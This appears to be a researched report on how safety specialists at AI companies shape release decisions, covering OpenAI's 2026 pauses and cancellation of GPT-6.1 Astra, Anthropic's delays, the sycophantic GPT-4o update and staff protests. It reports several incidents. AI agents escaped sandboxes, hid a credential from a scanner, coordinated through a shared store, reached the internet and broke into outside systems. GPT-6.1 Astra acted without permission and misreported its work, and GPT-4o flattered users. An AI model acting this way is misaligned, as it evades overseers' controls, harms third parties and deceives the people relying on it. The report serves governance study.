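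Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as "normal course". He said the company often builds a model, finds that it falls short of its standards and improves it before release, as 杨 reports in *Altman：GPT-6.1 Astra安全不达标*. According to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*, he added that the model had done only slightly worse on some safety tests, and that OpenAI held it back more out of extra caution than because of any large, frightening risk. If he is right, OpenAI stops or changes models fairly often because of test results, and outsiders rarely hear of it. But Altman was promoting other new models that week, which gave him a reason to make the cancellation sound routine.

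It remains unclear who made the decision. AP reported that the company's researchers had raised the concerns, but not whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the model, whether Jain could have stopped it alone, or whether any executive wanted to release it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that outsiders needed a way to find out how such decisions are made.

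The specialists may also have influenced the outcome by changing the tests. On 22 September, six days before the cancellation became public, OpenAI noted in the change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026) that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions. If evaluators compared GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra on the new tests, how they rewrote those tests could have affected how far GPT-6.1 Astra appeared to have regressed.

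### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

Before July 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained to work alone for long periods, and the model's persistence caused trouble. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in, so that it could post results on a public website. Its user had told it to post them only on the company's internal messaging system. In another case it split an access credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

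OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behaviour before staff began to use the model. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited use. OpenAI doesn't name the person who ordered the pause or say what the company lost by pausing. No customers were waiting for the model, which probably made the pause easier to agree to.

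A warning about other models had less effect. In May, agents in several training runs began using a shared software store as a message board, and found ways to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the store, and security staff blocked one route to the internet, rebuilt the system and let cybersecurity tests resume. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Within days of the restart, agents in those tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

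Somebody at OpenAI had an important part of the evidence about six weeks before the break-in, but the people who could have kept the tests shut down did not have it. Crozier found the same problem in French public agencies, where the people with the knowledge were not the people with the right to act. OpenAI concluded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. It has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

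On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI had given no public dates for this work, so it is hard to estimate how long products were delayed. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the extra monitoring takes about 20% of the computing used to run the models it covers. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing needed to investigate the break-in alone had cost $4 million to $15 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI did not plan to bill customers for the monitoring and that Anthropic saw no need to slow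 down.

Over a few days in early August 2026, evaluators saw large advances in the cybersecurity abilities of the first Astra model, which later became GPT-6 Astra. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from these results and from expert assessments that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official on OpenAI's "plans to delay the release", although no release date was known. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

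The specialists' finding had a clear effect here because OpenAI's framework already set out how to respond to it. An executive who wanted to continue as before would have had to dispute the finding or break a published rule. But the rule did not require a long wait, and the public release came less than four weeks after the finding.

OpenAI gave two accounts of what caused the August measures. It said in its announcement that the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra finding had both added urgency, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Forlini reported. The dates suggest that the break-in mattered more for the training pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July. Axios also reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff,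 told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". He said this before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The Astra finding probably made the restrictions stricter after the pause had begun. OpenAI has not explained who ordered the pause, or whether security engineers had to ask for it.

### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet, but it found that the system for looking up internet addresses still had outside access. It used that system to ask a public chatbot for help, first sending a test question about the capital of France and then 18 more questions.

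When OpenAI's monitors raised an alert, the training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff had the right to stop it but were unsure whether they should. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that they stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the alert was serious enough for OpenAI's 30-minute rule to apply, they took about five times as long as the rule allows.

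The company announced a wider pause on 25 September, covering all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case for the run had depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. Once that assumption failed, the safety case no longer supported continuing, regardless of what executives thought of the danger. The company also abandoned the model in the affected run, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. It did not give dates for the releases these runs were meant to support or estimate the cost.

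During the pause, security staff had AI agents try to escape from the research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings, which OpenAI then fixed, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had to confirm the repair and test its defences further before restarting, so the testers could strongly influence how long the pause lasted. Training resumed on 1 October. It is less clear who gave final permission. Thezvi notes that OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, published in September, list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers, but the company has not confirmed that all three approved the restart.

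The start date of the wider pause is also in some doubt. OpenAI counts 11 days to 1 October, which puts the start on 20 September. But the company wrote in its incident report that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. Condon reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. If the company decided on the wider pause only then, the prospect of bad publicity may have influenced the decision as much as the security team's findings did.

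### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's staff began using its Mythos model in February 2026, but the company waited until June to release a safer version to the public. The main concern was the model's cybersecurity abilities. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release. No earlier planned release date is known, so it is unclear how long the delay was or whether a warning from evaluators caused it. Penn's explanation does suggest that the product side accepted the delay.

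On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models and would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Training was due to begin in November and will now start in January at the earliest. The company has also postponed full internal deployment of a frontier model. Amodei cited no test result as a reason for these decisions. He wrote that the training delay "was not caused by any safety-related incidents", as quoted in UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

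He described the delays as costly but gave no figure. The timing was awkward because Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier and its share price had fallen below the offer price the week before the announcement. According to Eadicicco, the company has used the extra time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. UNN reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

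A specialist could still have prompted the delay. Amodei ruled out incidents, and reasonable concerns that incidents had occurred, but security engineers can find serious weaknesses before anybody exploits them. METR also published results in November indicating that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In the announcement, as reported, Amodei gave neither a security weakness nor METR's results as the reason, and did not say who will judge in January whether safety work has progressed far enough for training to begin.

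### Findings that moved a date

| Decision in 2026 | Known finding beforehand | Plan affected | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in staff use of OpenAI's long-running model | Unauthorised actions during use | Limited use already under way | Staff findings |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Break-in at Hugging Face | Training without public dates | The incident |
| Restrictions on OpenAI's first Astra model | Critical cybersecurity ability not ruled out | Release without a known date | Staff findings, through an existing rule |
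| OpenAI's September pause | An agent's access to the internet | Training and tests already under way | The incident, perhaps with public pressure |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and unauthorised action | October release | Staff findings that executives accepted |
| Later public access to Mythos | Strong cybersecurity abilities | Release without a known date | Unclear |
| Anthropic's training delay | None named | Training due in November | Executives' own caution |

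Of these decisions, only the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra involved both a planned release date and a known finding about the model's own behaviour. Earlier, in 2025, Altman postponed an OpenAI open-weight model due the following week because the company needed "time to run additional safety tests", according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*. But he was waiting for evidence, and the announcement mentioned no bad result.

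### Other reasons to cancel

Even for GPT-6.1 Astra, the researchers' findings may not have been enough by themselves. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, which probably made executives readier to worry about a model that acted without permission and misreported what it had done. The Hugging Face incident also changed what evaluators measured, and OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to it. Without its normal safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have behaved worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and still better than the model customers were using in August.

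Political pressure explains the timing of the announcement better than it explains the decision. On the same day, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until outsiders had approved its safeguards, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI therefore stood to benefit from looking careful. But Trump had just said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the company had little reason to cancel a model to please him. It could also have shown caution by pointing to the training pause it had announced three days earlier, without giving up an October release.

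Anthropic's strong new model should have pushed OpenAI towards release, but the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol made it easier to wait, since developers would still get something new at the conference. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost* describes Sol's launch as part of a price war between the two companies, in which a cheap model may matter more than a slightly better flagship. Competitive position could also help to explain Anthropic's decision two months later, since a company that still leads loses less by waiting. In September thezvi had urged Anthropic to use its lead to hold back its largest models until the end of the year.

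GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting when a task became difficult. But customers who leave work to an agent need to know what it has done, so the model's dishonesty was a commercial fault as well as a safety problem. Altman also said the model would not have been good for users. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the executives and the specialists probably wanted much the same thing, so the specialists didn't need a veto to prevail.

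Altman had already told Axios in early September that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set the pace from then on (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). The researchers still mattered, because without their tests he might not have known that GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse. Their influence in this case came from supplying information to executives who were willing to act on it. The cancellation provides little evidence about how they would have fared against a chief executive determined to launch.

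Reputation affects which cases become public. Reece presumes that OpenAI arranged the Wall Street Journal article so that developers would not expect GPT-6.1 Astra at the conference. If so, that would explain why the cancellation was publicised, but not the cancellation itself. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical of such announcements in general. He told the Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see".

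The public record omits delays that companies never disclosed. If Altman's account of normal practice is accurate, evaluators have often sent models back for more work without any announcement, and the public cases understate their influence. The delays that OpenAI's board committee requested also became public only in court. Companies can keep failures quiet too. OpenAI waited weeks to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki forum, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. Specialists may have warned about similar problems and failed to stop the work, but companies have little reason to announce that.

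## Releases that went ahead despite doubts or shortened tests

An executive can bypass her specialists without rejecting their advice, by releasing a model before they have reviewed it or by giving them too little time to find problems. Former employees, leaks and lawsuits have revealed such cases. Four well-documented ones involve OpenAI's models and date from 2022 to 2025, although some witnesses first described them under oath in 2026.

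### The India test

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up the review process for their joint Deployment Safety Board, which examined powerful models before their first release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review, and that their teams prepared detailed records for the board. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

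In an account published by The New York Times in June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India that year. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased, and others had told him that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed the account at the time, saying that the India tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

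A user in India did complain, posting hostile replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum on 23 November 2022. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but found them similar to those the new Bing gave three months later. Microsoft said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. This is compatible with Shaw's account, but Microsoft could also have used a newer model under the old name.

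In May 2026, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She did not think the model itself posed a major risk, but she wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably", as CryptoRank quotes her. TechCrunch reports that the deployment was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023.

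If Campbell and Kokotajlo are right, a product team could bypass the safety board by not submitting its model, because the board could review only the models submitted to it. By the time the board found out, people were already using the model, and stopping the test would have been harder than refusing it beforehand.

Microsoft also seems to have gone ahead with the wider launch in February 2023 against OpenAI's advice. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers from the early model. Within days of the launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, and Microsoft capped the length of conversations. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, argued that nobody could have discovered this behaviour in the lab. His argument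 has some merit, because the trouble appeared mostly in very long conversations, and Microsoft had limited the first release to a small group so that it could correct problems. But the user in India had reported much the same behaviour the previous November.

Companies can also bypass a review by declaring that it does not apply. In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Dupré (2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She said this was untrue. Dupré does not name the model or say whether it skipped the review. Under OpenAI's later rules, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a review applies in doubtful cases, which should make such claims easier to check.

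### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, the first major model to which the company could apply its new Preparedness Framework. Evaluators had one week to test it for catastrophic risks. Three people told the Washington Post that safety team members had felt pressure to hurry, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

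A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave a milder account. He acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week had been enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed them weeks ahead and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that work could begin as soon as the model arrived. In April he also agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests revealed anything alarming.

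This plan gave the evaluators some influence over which version customers would get. It probably also made a bad result easier for executives to accept, since the launch could still go ahead on the chosen day. But the plan covered only an alarming result. If a week of tests had left the evaluators unsure, they would have had to ask for a delay with the party already planned. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results, and hurried advisers are more likely to accept the evaluators' summary than to look for faults in it.

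OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future and pointed out that it had held back some features for further safety work. The main launch went ahead without GPT-4o's new voice feature, which many users had expected immediately. The Decoder reported that safety tests had delayed it until the autumn.

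OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which reported the safety results, came out on 8 August, about three months after the launch. The rules at the time allowed the company to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass and complained about the process. None of those quoted named a danger the tests had missed.

### From months to days

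In April 2025, nine months after the Post published OpenAI's promise of more time, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarised the findings. Some evaluators had less than a week to test a model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this reckless and thought OpenAI should have become more cautious. METR, an outside tester, also had "relatively little time" with OpenAI's o3 model, and less than with o1, according to *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

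OpenAI answered that automation had made testing faster. This is plausible for some of the work, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and mark the answers, which might take a team of people weeks. OpenAI also said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A company that updates a model every two months cannot spend six months testing each version, and a small change may not need that much testing.

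Automation is a weaker answer to two other complaints. In the most thorough tests, evaluators first retrain a model on specialised data to see what a determined expert could do with it. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder. The safety report for o3-mini, for instance, gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Evaluators had also tested "checkpoints", versions of a model still in training. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. If so, OpenAI could show it with little effort by repeating a sample of the tests on a finished model.

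The public summaries do not identify who set the shorter schedules. They also do not link those schedules to a particular harm, so it is hard to tell whether the evaluators needed the lost time or better tools had made it unnecessary. Some tests probably needed the time and others did not.

### The update that flattered its users

The best-documented case of overruled specialists began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It praised bad ideas, confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an unusually candid review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

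The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI already rewarded answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. People sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

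OpenAI checked the model in four ways before release. Automated evaluations measured its ability in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced model designers spent time talking to it, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The company also measured deception and invented facts, though mainly to track progress. Finally, in an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of people who still had the old one.

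*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose among many candidate versions. It ran A/B tests on a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in extravagant language.

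The two accounts differ on how clearly the specialists put their objection. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the team discussed sycophancy but recorded something vaguer in the test results. In that case, the decision-makers would have received a much weaker warning than the specialists could have given.

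OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update because of subjective impressions when the evaluations and user trials were positive. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account names the person who made the final decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April, and users began to complain at once. One user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI estimated in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

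Withdrawing HH only partly upheld the specialists' standard, because OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that Altman's remarks implied was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. The longer use of other sycophantic versions may have done more harm. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating.

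### How the numbers outranked the testers

Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The specialists were at a disadvantage because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It was researching emotional reliance, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but neither had produced a score that could delay a release. With a test like the sycophancy evaluation Anthropic had developed in 2022, the Model Behavior team could have presented a score in the discussion.

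The favourable evidence was also less independent than it looked, because the A/B test counted clicks on the thumbs-up button, and those clicks had also helped to train the model. If the model had learned to win approval by flattery, that flaw would therefore improve its results in the test. As in the earlier example with several reviewers, the training signal and the A/B test were prone to miss the same flaw, and the model designers were the reviewers most likely to notice it.

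Averages can also hide rare harms. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the old version would have seven such users in a trial of 10,000 people. If the new version had 14, the difference could easily be chance, even if somebody counted the cases, and it would not be visible in an average of thousands of approving clicks. Among 800 million users, the same doubling would affect another 560,000 people. A tester who talks to the model for an afternoon cannot measure this risk either, but she can notice that it agrees with a delusion.

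Good measurements may make executives more willing to overrule specialists in general. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior accepts advice when she does not know the facts herself. An executive who sees that users prefer a new version and return to it more often has reason to think she knows the facts, and her confidence rises even if the measurements leave out the fact that matters.

Staff cuts are another possible explanation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI had substantially reduced its safety workforce in the year before the update. More staff might have finished a sycophancy test in time, but specialists at the company did notice the problem and were overruled.

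OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an impression and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy to its launch evaluations and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

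The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that a model's behaviour can now stop a release at OpenAI. However, researchers had compared the model with its predecessor and found it less honest, so the case is weaker evidence for the more demanding part of the promise, that an expert's unease can outweigh good metrics. Commercial pressure has also continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

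### Dates, defaults and awkward objections

| Release | Launch date | Specialists' position | Who decided | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | No public date | Bypassed, according to Campbell and Kokotajlo | Microsoft | Unclear |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Set before testing began | One week for tests | OpenAI's leaders | Promise of more time |
| OpenAI models, early 2025 | Varied | Days for some tests | Unclear | Greater use of automation |
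| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Not announced in advance | Heard and overruled | OpenAI; person not named | Behaviour can block a launch |

A fixed launch date explains the hurry over GPT-4o in 2024 and probably some of the hurry in 2025. It explains much less about why OpenAI shipped the sycophantic update despite testers' doubts. The company expected that update to be so minor that it did not announce it beforehand, so waiting a few weeks would have caused little public embarrassment.

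In more of the cases, the default was to ship. OpenAI asked whether the doubts about the April 2025 update were strong enough to withhold it, so the testers had to make the case for waiting. In 2024 even the fallback plan was to launch. In the India test, if the witnesses are right, the model reached users before the reviewers knew there was anything to decide. If the default had been to wait, Microsoft would have needed the board's answer, and the product team in 2025 would have had to explain why HH felt wrong to people whose job was to judge its tone.

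The specialists' objections were also hard to compare with a threshold. "The board has not seen this model" identifies no danger, and "we need another month" may sound like a complaint about workload. An executive can easily compare two scores, but to act on a specialist's feeling that something is off, she has to trust the specialist. This may be why OpenAI's remedies included new tests as well as a promise to listen. Once a concern has a score, its influence no longer depends on one team's standing in the company, although there will be no score for the next unexpected fault.

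OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. This is a different kind of case, because the leaders responsible missed a warning rather than overruling one.

### Who gets heard afterwards

Most of this record comes from leaks and visible failures, which makes specialists look right more often than they are. Suppose testers have doubts about ten updates, the company releases all ten, and two go badly. Reporters will investigate those two and find that somebody had warned about each, but they will hear little about the eight that went well. Blocking all ten would have prevented two failures but also withheld eight good updates. That might be sensible for models that could help to build weapons and excessive for changes in tone.

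Some of the overruled specialists may have been wrong. The evaluators who wanted more time for GPT-4o did not expect to find a catastrophic risk, and another month of testing might have confirmed this at considerable expense. Campbell considered the model in India fairly harmless. She argued that people should get used to following the process before a dangerous model comes along, and a harmless outcome does not refute that argument.

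The record also leaves out warnings that never reached a reporter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that the India test was the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the New York Times article. It suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the former employees gave so little detail. OpenAI has probably attracted more scrutiny than its competitors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries alone interviewed more than 40 of its current and former employees, and several insiders testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. So the concentration of cases at OpenAI is poor evidence that Google, Meta or xAI overrule their specialists less often.

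Some failures do not look like failures at first. GG had been in use for about a month before HH replaced it, and OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring GG. If HH had been slightly less flattering, users might not have protested, and the testers who disliked it would have seemed fussy.

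## Refusal, resignation and public dissent by technical staff

Specialists who have no say in the official review, or who have lost the argument there, can still refuse to do the work, organise their colleagues, resign or go to the press. None of this gives them a right to stop a deployment, and it works only if executives would rather change the decision than accept the consequences.

Theories about hard-to-replace staff predict that a refusal matters most when nobody else can easily do the job. The effect of a threat to resign depends more on how many people make it. A company with 50 evaluators will barely notice one departure, but it could not test a model on time if 40 left together. The threat is also more credible from people who already have another job offer. Public attention can help someone with none of these advantages, though it rarely concerns a particular release.

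### The engineers who would not build an air gap

In early 2018 a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to work on an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from others on the network. They did not want Google to help the government wage war. Without such features Google would struggle to win sensitive contracts, including parts of a Pentagon cloud deal worth at least $10 billion. According to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), Google's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, heard the engineers' objections and said the feature would have to wait. Another person familiar with the matter said only that the group had reduced the feature's scope.

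The "Group of Nine", as colleagues called the engineers who refused to build the feature, were influential and much admired, and executives may have feared that the refusal would spread if they gave the job to somebody else. Scarce skills explain little of the group's influence, since Bloomberg News reported that the feature was not very difficult and that Google could easily have found other engineers to build it.

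More than 4,000 Google employees, about 5% of its full-time staff, signed a petition against Project Maven, under which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. At least 12 resigned. Google published principles that ruled out work on weapons and let the contract expire in March 2019. Current and former employees told Bloomberg News that a smaller protest by nine engineers had been a catalyst for the larger one.

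The protest therefore ended a deployment at Google, but the Pentagon kept using AI on drone footage. Palantir took over the work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The refusal to build the air gap only delayed it. In April 2024 Google announced that American intelligence agencies and the Defense Department could use its air-gapped cloud for Top Secret work. Palmer called this a significant milestone in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*. Google had published no launch date for the earlier feature, so it is hard to say how long the refusal delayed it.

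In April 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. They argued that Google could not see how the Pentagon used its models on a network cut off from the internet. Google signed a deal for such work the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and that Google had agreed to change its safety filters at the government's request.

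In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) gives several reasons why staff had less leverage than in 2018. Layoffs had made jobs less secure. Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that the Maven protesters had used to organise, and many employees did not know about the deal. Competitors had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them. The money at stake had also grown, from a contract worth a few million dollars to a market worth tens of billions.

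Google did withdraw from one military project that year, a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms. The Next Web reports that it dropped out in February after an internal ethics review. If the review prompted the withdrawal, an official internal process succeeded where a public appeal with hundreds of signatures failed two months later, though leaving the contest also meant giving up much less.

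### The letter that brought Altman back

OpenAI's board, the company's highest formal authority, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). On Tuesday the company agreed to rehire him, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

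OpenAI's staff had nearly every advantage that the Google protesters lacked. Microsoft had promised a job to every employee who wanted one, other companies were offering to match salaries, and investors were considering legal action against the board. The signatories were also protected by their numbers, since the first few people to defy a board risk their jobs, but no board can dismiss 97% of its staff. Once that many have signed, the pressure shifts to those who haven't. Wccftech cites a Business Insider report in which some employees said they felt pushed to sign, and several called the move to Microsoft a bluff.

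The OpenAI employees' threat to resign may well have been a bluff, because leaving would have cost them a lot of money. Fortune (2023) reported that they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion and had not yet been paid. A venture capital firm had reportedly helped to draft their letter. The signatories also worded the threat cautiously, writing that they "may choose to resign", as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. But the directors could not find out whether the staff meant it without risking the company.

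The staff overturned the board's formal decision to dismiss Sam Altman, but not on technical grounds. The signatories came from the whole company and objected to how the directors had behaved. The board's decision had not been about a test result either. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that the reasons concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a later board and concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to the summary OpenAI published. The firm also found that the board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, though his conduct did not oblige it to.

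Safety procedures came into the dispute as evidence about Altman's honesty. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". One part concerned what Altman had told Mira Murati about a lawyer's opinion on the Deployment Safety Board and GPT-4 Turbo. This is probably the incident Murati later described under oath. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever conceded that he had relied on Murati's account and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

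Sutskever, the board member who knew most about the technology, had wanted Altman dismissed, but he sided with the staff and signed their letter within days. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, a reason that had little to do with the technology.

The episode is not known to have affected any particular release, but the publicity led some OpenAI customers to approach Anthropic and Cohere. The episode also matters for later releases, because staff can press for a model's release as well as against it. If a board held back a lucrative model, employees whose shares would lose value could send it the same kind of letter.

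### Warnings from people who leave

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led safety research together, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of the board later that month and gave it 90 days to examine the company's safeguards. Altman was a member. The departures may have hastened the committee's creation, but OpenAI is not known to have delayed or changed any release because of them.

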